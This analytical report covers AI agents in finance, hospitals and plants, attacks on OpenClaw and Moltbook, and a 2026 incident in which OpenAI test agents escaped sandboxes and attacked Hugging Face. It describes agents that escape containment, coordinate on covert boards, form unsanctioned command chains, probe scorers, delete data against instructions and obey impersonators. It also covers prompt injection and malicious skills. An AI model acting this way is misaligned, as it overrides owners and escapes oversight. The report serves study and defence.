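There is little public evidence about agents inside financial firms. FINRA staff have spoken to many member firms about them, and Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents are moving from discussion into early practical use. He describes six types, including agents for customer conversations, software development and fraud detection, but names no firms and gives no failure rates. FINRA's members still use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, which carries less risk than moving money.

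The trade execution agent, one of Ruppert's types, analyses the market, devises a strategy and carries out the transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight. If no separate system or person approves a trade before the agent executes it, the firm has combined duties that it would normally divide among its staff.

The known incidents mostly involve agents that banks do not operate. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Khaleej Times. This is evidence that attackers use agents, but it does not show whether banks control their own agents.

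US lawmakers have also raised concerns about outside agents, which have reportedly taken unauthorised actions in consumers' bank accounts, according to FedScoop. A bank may find this hard to detect because, if a customer gives an agent their login details, the bank may see an ordinary login and have no record of what the customer asked the agent to do. The OCC's framework therefore suggests that a bank's plans for failures may also cover outside agents that use its services.

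Senator Ruben Gallego warned that agents watching for risk on their customers' behalf could start a run on banks. This has not happened. But if thousands of agents read the same bad news and each moves its customer's savings, the combined withdrawals could drain the bank, even if each decision is sensible on its own. Better permissions would not prevent this, because every customer has the right to withdraw their money.

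Regulators are also starting to use agents. According to Greenberg Traurig, the FCA plans to have a "market first responder agent" supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, so that its supervisors can do more complex work. If a firm disputes the agent's findings and asks who authorised them, the FCA will face the same questions as the firms it regulates.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

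Regulators have good reasons to rely on existing duties. A bank that pays a fraudster has the same problem, and its customers need the same protection, whether a clerk or an agent sent the money. The OCC wants examiners to judge each use by its risks and not to restrict a bank merely because its technology is new, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Detailed rules for today's agents could also become outdated within a year or two.

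Critics reply that general duties leave banks to guess what regulators will accept. The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. This is weak support for special rules on agents, because few people used generative AI in 2021, so the starting number was presumably small, and the lawsuits need not involve agents or banks.

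Joshi and colleagues more usefully criticise standards for specifying what a firm must control but not how its software should enforce the control when an agent acts. A bank can have a rule against unauthorised payments, a named manager and a complete inventory, and still have a payment system that accepts an approval triggered by the clerk's own request.

Existing duties also depend on examiners who can enforce them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three banking agencies to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. She says the changes leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. If she is right, the argument that existing duties are enough is weaker.

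Regulators could clarify how segregation of duties applies to agents. They could state that two agents acting on one person's authority do not count as two people, and that an approval needs evidence from outside the request itself. A separate rulebook for agents seems unnecessary because the same principle already applies to banks. A clerk who approves their own payment through a second login already breaks the rule, and a clerk who does so through a second agent should be treated the same way.

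## Hospitals and industrial plants: confidential records and physical consequences

Mistakes are harder to repair in hospitals and industrial plants than in banks. A bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent payment, and it can reimburse the customer if the recall fails, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again or undo a chemical burn. Refusing a request can also cause harm in both places, because a doctor may need a record at once and a pump may need to stop within minutes.

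In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this rules out most work on patient records and any direct control of a plant. Yet the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, and some of their detailed advice, such as requiring human approval for high-impact actions, is useful only to organisations that already use agents for riskier work.

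### What US health-privacy rules require

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its rules bind health care providers, insurers and the outside companies that handle patient data for them.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule contains a "minimum necessary" standard, which resembles least privilege. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), explains that an organisation must take reasonable steps to limit the patient information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. A hospital must specify which groups of staff need patient information, which types they need and under what conditions. It may let doctors and nurses see entire records, but it must state this explicitly in its policy and justify it.

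The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives information for treatment. The legal definition of treatment, quoted in TechTarget's *OCR updates HIPAA FAQs following health tech initiative launch*, includes referring a patient from one provider to another, so a family doctor can send a heart specialist a full history. Billing has no such general exemption.

HIPAA's Security Rule allows only "persons or software programs" with access rights to reach electronic patient information, according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the official text of that section. The organisation must give each user a unique name or number, verify the identity of whoever seeks access, and record and examine activity in the systems that contain or use the data. Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), written for the US military health system, explains that the unique identifier connects a user to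 actions taken "by or on behalf of that user". A useful log entry would therefore name both the agent and the clinician it was working for.

The Security Rule fits agents better than the Privacy Rule does, because it mentions software programs. The Privacy Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires an organisation to identify the people in its workforce who need access. An agent isn't a member of the workforce, so a hospital has to decide whose role should limit the agent's access. The sensible choice is the role of the person the agent is working for, with access narrowed to the current task.

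The health department proposed an update to the Security Rule in January 2025, but the projected date for final action has slipped from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The proposal would require an inventory of technology, a map of the network and a yearly compliance audit. An inventory might reveal agents that nobody remembers activating, like ServiceNow's Record Management agent, but it would not show what one agent may pass to another.

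### A referral through four agents

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with chest pain to a hospital's heart department. The patient also has HIV and was once treated for depression. The hospital uses four agents:

1. The intake agent reads the referral letter and opens a case.
2. The records agent retrieves the patient's history and summarises it for the heart specialist.
3. The scheduling agent books a test and sends the patient a reminder.
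4. The billing agent asks the insurer to approve the test.

The hospital lets heart specialists see the entire record, so the records agent may read all of it on the specialist's behalf. It writes: "Chest pain on exertion. HIV, well controlled. Treated for depression in 2023. Needs a stress test within two weeks." This is a good summary for the specialist, who has to check whether the patient's HIV drugs interact with heart drugs.

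The records agent saves the summary in the shared case file, where the other agents can read it. The table shows how much more information they get than they need for their work.

| Agent | What it needs | What else the summary reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Name, contact details, type of test, deadline, any access needs | Symptoms, HIV, depression |
| Billing | Name, insurer, code for the test, the diagnosis that justifies it | HIV, depression |

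The record system would block the scheduling agent from opening the HIV result, but the agent can already read the diagnosis in the case file. It might add "please bring your HIV medication" as a helpful reminder in a text message to a phone the patient shares with relatives. The billing agent might attach the whole summary to its request to the insurer.

The access check failed to prevent this because it protects the original record and does not follow copies. A stricter rule would make a summary at least as confidential as everything used to write it:

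readers(summary) = readers(referral letter) ∩ readers(HIV result) ∩ readers(psychiatric notes)

Only someone allowed to read all three sources could then read the summary. Software can apply this rule without understanding the text, by recording which files the agent opened. The rule is cautious because it counts every opened file, even if the agent used nothing from it. On its own, it would leave the scheduling agent with no information to work from, so the hospital needs a separate, smaller message for each administrative task.

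The audit trail has a similar gap. The record system logs one legitimate read by the records agent, but it doesn't log the scheduling agent's later read of the summary, which happens outside that system. To record this disclosure, the hospital would also have to log access to the case file, as the Security Rule already requires for any system that contains patient data.

### What a proper handoff would contain

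A handoff to the scheduling agent could consist of a few fixed fields:

- the patient's identifier and preferred contact method;
- the specialist on whose authority the agent is acting;
- the purpose, which is to book a stress test;
- the deadline and any need for an interpreter or a wheelchair;
- an expiry time, after which the agent loses access to the case.

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the case and reject any others, much as in Ma and colleagues' repaired delegation workflow. If a model wrote the message, the HIV diagnosis could reappear in a "notes" field. The billing agent would get its own version, with the insurer's details and the codes for the test and the chest pain. An agent that needed more would have to request a specific document from the record system, which would check the agent's permissions again.

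Fixed fields leave out information that is sometimes useful, such as a patient's fear of hospitals. Losing such information would be dangerous when one doctor hands a patient to another, which is a good reason to keep free text for clinical handoffs. The loss matters much less when clinical agents pass work to administrative agents, and the hospital can add a field if staff keep missing something.

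The same approach works between organisations. The health department lets a hospital handle routine disclosures under a standard protocol but requires someone to review each unusual disclosure individually. A standard protocol suits a fixed set of billing fields, but if the insurer's agent asks for "any relevant history", the hospital should treat the request as unusual and have a person review it.

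HIPAA also permits, but does not require, a hospital to rely on an insurer's judgement of how much information the insurer needs, provided this is reasonable in the circumstances. A hospital agent that accepted every such claim would in effect let the insurer's agent decide what the hospital discloses. HHS's *Minimum Necessary* confirms that the insurer must also limit what it asks for, but the hospital can't see whether the insurer's agent did so.

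In November 2026, the health department appears to have dropped a proposal to loosen these limits by exempting disclosures for coordinating an individual's care from the minimum necessary standard. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, commenters persuaded the department that the exemption would erode public confidence in medical privacy. The final rule takes effect on 19 January 2027.

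Some requests cannot wait for normal permissions, so the Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. A hospital should let clinicians, but not agents, start that procedure, because an attacker could plant a false claim of an emergency in a referral letter that an agent reads. Staff can review each use afterwards.

The referral example is invented, and the closest measurements come from outside medicine. Ma and colleagues simulated companies that held no medical data, under settings that made disclosure likely, so their results cannot be used to estimate the disclosure rate in working hospitals. A hospital could measure its own rate by running referrals for invented patients, each with one sensitive fact irrelevant to the booking, and counting how many scheduling and billing messages reveal it. The count would have to include paraphrases, which an exact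 text search would miss.

### Why stopping an agent can be dangerous in a plant

Operational technology consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December, gives voluntary advice on using AI in these systems.

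CISA and its partner agencies divide a plant's systems into layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, then local controllers that regulate a process automatically, then supervisory systems, and the company's business network at the top. Language models typically work in the business layer, potentially on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

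A simple example shows what could go wrong if a company ignored this advice. Suppose an agent fills a storage tank with a corrosive liquid. The tank is 60% full when the agent opens the inlet valve, and the level rises by 4 percentage points a minute. The agent plans to close the valve at 80%, after five minutes. If nobody closes it, the tank overflows after

(100 − 60) / 4 = 10 minutes.

An agent that opens a valve at the wrong time could cause a spill that injures someone, and rolling back the software would not help. Stopping the agent after it has opened the valve is also dangerous, because the valve stays open until it receives another command. The agent might stop because its credential expires, a security tool suspends it for unusual behaviour, or its connection to a model in the cloud fails. By contrast, an email agent shut down halfway through a task usually leaves only an unsent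 draft.

Human approval can fail in the same way. When the level reaches 80%, five minutes remain, so the approval works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to close the valve < 5 minutes.

If an operator takes two minutes to notice the request and three to check it, and the valve takes another minute to close, the response takes six minutes and the tank overflows. An enforcement point that required approval for every valve command would have caused the accident.

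One solution is to require approval for opening the valve but not for closing it, since closing it protects the tank. This cannot be a general rule, because closing a valve that supplies cooling water could overheat a reactor. Engineers have to decide which state is safe for each piece of equipment.

The tank would be safer still if the agent never sent valve commands. The agent could ask the local controller to fill the tank to 80%, and the controller would close the valve itself. A separate level switch could close the valve at 90% if the controller failed. The tank would then be safe even if the agent was hijacked, disconnected or wrong about the level.

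### What the cyber agencies advise

The guidance on agents and the guidance on operational technology overlap, but the second puts more weight on keeping equipment running.

| Subject | Guidance on agents (May 2026) | Guidance on operational technology (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Minimum access for the task, temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and a fresh check of each request | Send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a permanent way in |
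| Human approval | Required before high-impact actions; system designers or operators decide which actions these are, never the agent | Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved |
| Fallback | When uncertain, stop and escalate to a person; keep some functions working if others fail | Return to conventional automation or manual control |

Sending data only from the equipment to the agent is the most dependable of these measures, because a hijacked agent then has no route to the equipment. The agent can only make recommendations, but this is often acceptable. In a fictional example from CISA, a company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. That leaves time for a person to read the prediction and schedule the repair, so the company would gain little by giving the system control of the generator.

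If an agent needs to act, its permissions should be current. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. It also says that agents should not change their own privileges, and that any delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. These are good rules for starting a physical operation, but if a delegation expires once the valve is open, the expiry must trigger a handover to the controller. Otherwise, it will cause the same overflow.

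The advice to stop and escalate needs the same adjustment. Stopping is usually safe in an office, but when an agent in a plant is instructed to stop, conventional equipment has to take over, as the operational technology guidance describes. That guidance also advises operators to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems and to write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI. The two documents are compatible, but a company that followed only the guidance on agents could overlook the need for this fallback.

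The guidance on agents recommends both agreement among several agents and approval by a person for high-stakes actions. The extra agents may add little protection if they use the same model and data, as with the bank's forged invoice. In a plant, a second sensor that measures the level independently would be a better check than a second agent that reads the first sensor.

Manual control is a reliable fallback only if staff still have the skills for it. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further errors. They suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also recommend that operators make sure they can disable AI features in equipment they buy, and ask whether the equipment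 can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

Logs should identify the AI system separately from ordinary machines and users. Otherwise, someone investigating the spill might be unable to tell whether an operator, the controller or an agent opened the valve.

Both documents provide little public evidence about agents in plants. They illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and report no failure rates for agents that control equipment. The case for keeping language models away from safety decisions therefore depends on their known unreliability and on ordinary engineering caution. These reasons are enough to justify the advice, given how serious an error could be, but a company cannot use them to estimate how often an agent would make one.

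### Different defaults for records and equipment

For administrative work in a hospital, it is safer to refuse agents access by default. If a scheduling agent lacks a permission, the appointment may be late, but staff can still book it by hand. If the agent has too much access and reveals a diagnosis, deleting the message does not undo the disclosure. Checks should therefore happen before information leaves the record system, even if they slow the work.

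In a plant, timing and availability matter more than confidentiality, because a control system that responds six minutes late can injure people even if its data is fully protected. Confidentiality still matters, since network diagrams and safety documents are valuable to attackers. Access checks must either finish within the time the process allows or apply only to actions that can wait, and conventional equipment must be able to take over when a check fails.

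A single hospital may need both defaults. An agent that books appointments should lose access as soon as anything looks wrong. But an agent connected to a pump that delivers medicine should not be able to leave the pump without a controller, because suddenly stopping some drugs is as dangerous as giving too much.

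## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents with no common administrator

Nobody controls all the agents that people run with OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants. A hospital that controls both its scheduling agents and its pumps can choose different defaults for them, but each OpenClaw owner installs a copy, chooses a language model and decides what the agent may use. In early 2026, many of these agents met on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's founder could close its database or cancel its keys but had no authority over the computers where the agents ran. Moltbook is therefore an open environment in Reid and colleagues' framework.

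Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the name resembled Claude, and then OpenClaw at the end of January. He said he built it within weeks using AI-written code, with little testing or attention to security, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026).

### What an agent can reach

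OpenClaw centres on a gateway, a program on the owner's computer that connects the agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when a message arrives, the gateway sends the model the chat history, skills and permitted tools. The agent can then work with files, run commands, manage email and calendars, and browse the web, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*.

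In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note that an agent on a personal computer can by default use every file, credential and service on the machine. The gateway also starts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so the agent can act without a new message from its owner.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that these defaults are meant for a gateway used by one person, or by a team whose members trust each other. Commands therefore run without an approval prompt. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. If an owner adds such an agent to a group chat, another member could ask it to open the owner's files, unless the owner has restricted its tools. OpenClaw advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways.

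Owners can extend an agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions, scripts and other files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, they can write their own skills or get them from the official registry, ClawHub, or from elsewhere. A skill's code can use the agent's tools and data, so installing a skill carries much the same risk as installing a program.

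Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, an owner gave an agent a sign-up link, the agent registered, and Moltbook issued it an API key for posting. Agents could then post, comment, vote and send private messages. They also read text from strangers' agents, often while they had access to their own owners' credentials.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the end of January, but they belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. People could also pose as agents and post. Some posts seemed to show agents plotting to avoid human observers, but TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* cites a CNBC report that people appeared to have directed each interaction. The posts are therefore poor evidence of what agents do unprompted.

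### Moltbook's open database

The ownership figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the cloud security company Wiz describes how it got into the site's database. Moltbook's web page contained a database key that any visitor could find. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, which are rules about which records each user may read or change. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

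The exposed data included API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Closing the database took several attempts.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, votes and other tables |
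| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

Wiz edited a post to prove that an outsider could, but it reported no misuse by anyone else. Others may still have misused the flaw, since another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had found it independently.

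The ability to edit posts was probably more dangerous than the leak. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post, and thousands of agents might have read it, including some that could run commands on their owners' computers.

Moltbook reset all its agents' keys after the breach, according to TechRadar. But some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys in private messages, and Moltbook could not cancel those. Each owner had to replace them at OpenAI, and so had to know that their agent had shared them.

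### Malicious skills and exposed gateways

The evidence of deliberate attacks on ClawHub is stronger. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then in the registry and found that 341 were malicious. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, although their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%.

Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 skills to a single campaign. These skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers, and included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and other private data. Two skills instead hid a backdoor in otherwise working code, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

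ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 malicious skills, found between 27 January and 1 February. These skills may overlap with Koi's. The malware was real and at least one of the attackers' servers was active, but neither source gives the number of people who lost data. Koi sells software that checks skills, so it benefits from concern about their safety.

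Skills can also expose credentials through carelessness, without their creators intending to steal anything. Snyk, another security company, found that 283 of 3,984 skills had critical flaws that exposed credentials, according to TechInformed.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill published on ClawHub. The scan compares the skill with known malware, and a language model then examines what the skill's code and instructions do. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes. OpenClaw acknowledges that this is "not a silver bullet", because instructions in ordinary language can mislead an agent even when the skill contains no malware.

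Some owners left their OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet. Bitsight, a security company, counted 679 exposed instances on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget. An exposed instance may still require a password. When Jamieson O'Reilly checked several dozen by hand, he found eight completely open, Xakep reports. OpenClaw trusted connections that seemed to come from the same computer, and a badly configured proxy could make all internet traffic look local.

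Researchers at Oasis Security found that a malicious website could take control of an OpenClaw agent even if the agent's gateway accepted only local connections. The website could repeatedly guess the gateway's password through the owner's browser. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, which mentions no attacks that used the flaw.

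### Agents that obeyed strangers

Shapira and colleagues used six OpenClaw agents to test how an agent responds when a stranger simply asks it for something, which none of these disclosures shows. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also used email, and they could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

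Each agent had an owner who controlled its configuration. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The table lists some cases in which an agent followed instructions from someone other than its owner.

| What the non-owner did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of emails | Ash returned 124 records, and later the text of nine unrelated emails |
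| Asked for emails in which the researchers had planted private data | Jarvis disclosed a Social Security number and a bank account number |
| Asked for the deletion of an email that contained a secret | Ash wiped its own email setup and reported success, but the email remained on the server |
| Used the owner's display name in a new private chat | Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted a new administrator |
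| Edited a rulebook that the agent had agreed to follow | Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to make other agents shut down |
| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | Ash and Flux exchanged messages for at least nine days |

Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Nothing outside the model checked the requests, so disclosure depended on how the researcher worded them.

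The impersonation worked for a similar reason. Ash had detected the same trick in a shared channel, because a Discord user's ID stays the same when the display name changes. In a new private chat, Ash had no record of that exchange and relied on the name and tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's instructions. Having the gateway check the ID before the message reaches the model would be safer.

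The rulebook attack resembles the planted ServiceNow ticket, except that the attacker could keep changing the text. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the attacker a possible route to that agent.

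### Agents that resisted

The agents also refused many harmful requests. In one test, an agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, along with more than 14 variations of a fake administrator override. In another, an agent refused to forge an email sender's address, even when the researcher called the request a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed the private data, would not edit the stored emails directly, although it had technical access to them.

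Some of this resistance was weaker than it looked. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking for confirmation through the Discord account, where an impostor would have given the same answer as the owner.

A non-owner also asked Doug and Mira each to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used Claude Opus 4.6. When they later compared their activities in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira said it would stop accepting such requests from that person. Agents can therefore pass each other useful warnings as well as harmful instructions.

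### What the case studies can establish

Shapira and colleagues tested whether particular failures could happen, which a single example is enough to show. They did not try to measure how often failures occur or record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a reader who saw only the success would overestimate how easy impersonation was.

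The study cannot show which model is safer either, because the agents faced different tests. The conditions were also unusual. The researchers had removed tool restrictions, and people started most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run.

OpenClaw's developers could reasonably object that the study used the software in a way they do not support. Their current trust model does not cover adversarial users who share one agent, and they treat prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also bypasses a policy, login or sandbox. This objection is fair for the Discord cases, where the owner could have restricted who could message the agent, but it is less convincing for email, because an assistant that manages an inbox has to read messages from strangers.

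### What each party can control

OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who may message the agent and then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. Platforms and registries can add their own protections.

| Party | What it can control | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who can message the agent, which tools and accounts it has, and whether it runs in a sandbox | What strangers write and how their agents behave |
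| Platform, such as Moltbook | Its database, registration limits, keys and posts | What an agent does on its owner's computer or on other platforms |
| Skill registry, such as ClawHub | Scans, warnings and removals | Skills from other sources and copies that people have already installed |

Owners' instructions are a poor substitute for these controls. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting, but it deleted hundreds of her emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to TechTarget. A credential without delete permission would have prevented the deletions.

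OpenClaw has adopted this approach for some of the gateway's own settings. Before version 2026.4.23, it kept a list of changes that agents could not make. It now permits only a short list of changes and rejects all others, according to OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities. This is safer because it also blocks changes to dangerous settings that the developers overlooked.

### Problems that need collective action

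Even careful owners and platforms cannot easily recognise an agent that has caused trouble elsewhere. Banning an agent from Moltbook did not affect its access to Discord, and Wiz found that anyone could register new Moltbook agents without limit. A shared identity system could link an agent to an accountable owner across platforms, but someone would have to issue and revoke the identities, and people with good reasons for anonymity might lose it.

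A shared reputation system would depend on the agents' identities. Moltbook gave agents "karma" scores, but anyone who controlled many agents may have been able to vote many times. Anyone who stole an agent's key also gained that agent's reputation. One exposed key belonged to an agent with more than 500,000 karma.

Agents can also spread false accusations. After Ash posted about the email it had tried to delete, another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, although the secret's owner had asked for the deletion. In a test after the two-week study, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and accused a named man of planning to harm people. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts within minutes. A reputation system would therefore need to require evidence for each claim and allow appeals, or attackers could use it to discredit others.

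Reid and colleagues describe governance in open environments as polycentric, meaning that several independent bodies each govern part of the system. They also consider limiting an agent to a narrow set of tasks instead. This is more practical for most owners today because they can do it without waiting for others to agree.

Some collective protection already exists. VirusTotal checks files for both ClawHub and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, so malware identified on one site can be recognised on the other. This works because files have fixed digital fingerprints, but an agent that changes its name, model and instructions has no equivalent.

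### The case for openness

Open software lets owners keep their data on their own computers, inspect the code and choose the model. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.5's provider repeatedly cut off an agent's answers about censorship research and the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. An OpenClaw owner facing this can switch to another provider, but someone who uses a closed assistant may have no alternative model.

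Closed products are not necessarily safer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies often base proprietary agents on influential open-source projects such as OpenClaw and may copy the code directly. Central control can also concentrate risk, as Moltbook's single database did.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted text, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to a computer. It recommends changing the design instead of relying on the model to reason better. An open-source project can make such changes, for example by turning its sandbox on by default and letting experienced owners turn it off.

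OpenClaw 2.0, released by the end of August 2026, includes a sandbox for untrusted code, but the sandbox is off by default. Its new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk. These details come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

The project has otherwise become more professional. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. Jamieson O'Reilly became its security adviser, though he told Infosecurity Magazine that "there's no perfectly secure set-up". In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security company Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. It also reported that OpenClaw had fixed all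 that needed action. Some arose because permissions did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps, or because a running task kept its access after it was revoked.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, and hired its two founders. Existing users could continue using the site, but Meta indicated that this might be temporary, according to bzh.life's *Meta придбала соцмережу для ШІ-ботів Moltbook* (2026), which cites Axios. In a statement quoted in Techzine's *Meta acquires Moltbook, social network for AI agents* (2026), Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. If other services accepted such a directory, it could become the shared identity system that Moltbook lacked, but a single company would then decide which agents to recognise.

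## Hugging Face and the Medicare portal: agents that reached other organisations' systems

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of two organisations without permission, unlike the agents on Moltbook, which had all registered there. One agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. About three weeks later, several hundred agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had authority over its agents and each victim over its own systems, but they had no agreed way to establish whose agent had done what or to warn each other.

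### How isolated agents came to work together

The Hugging Face attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and meant to work alone. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal package store, and many of them received the same credential for it.

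In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents turned this store into a message board. In May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. OpenAI cleared the board in early July, but agents soon built a new one. Some also escaped from the test environment to the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

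Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models and carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The board also led to a chain of command that no person had set up. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent other agents hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents' records at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The agent was in effect an orchestrator, though nobody had given it the authority to assign this work.

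Agents sometimes recognised the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR later concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer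 worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The credentials were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so all the other agents could use them too. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

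### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store, asking for a missing file |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices both this and the message board |
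| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline, removes the shared credential from new work and resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
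| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
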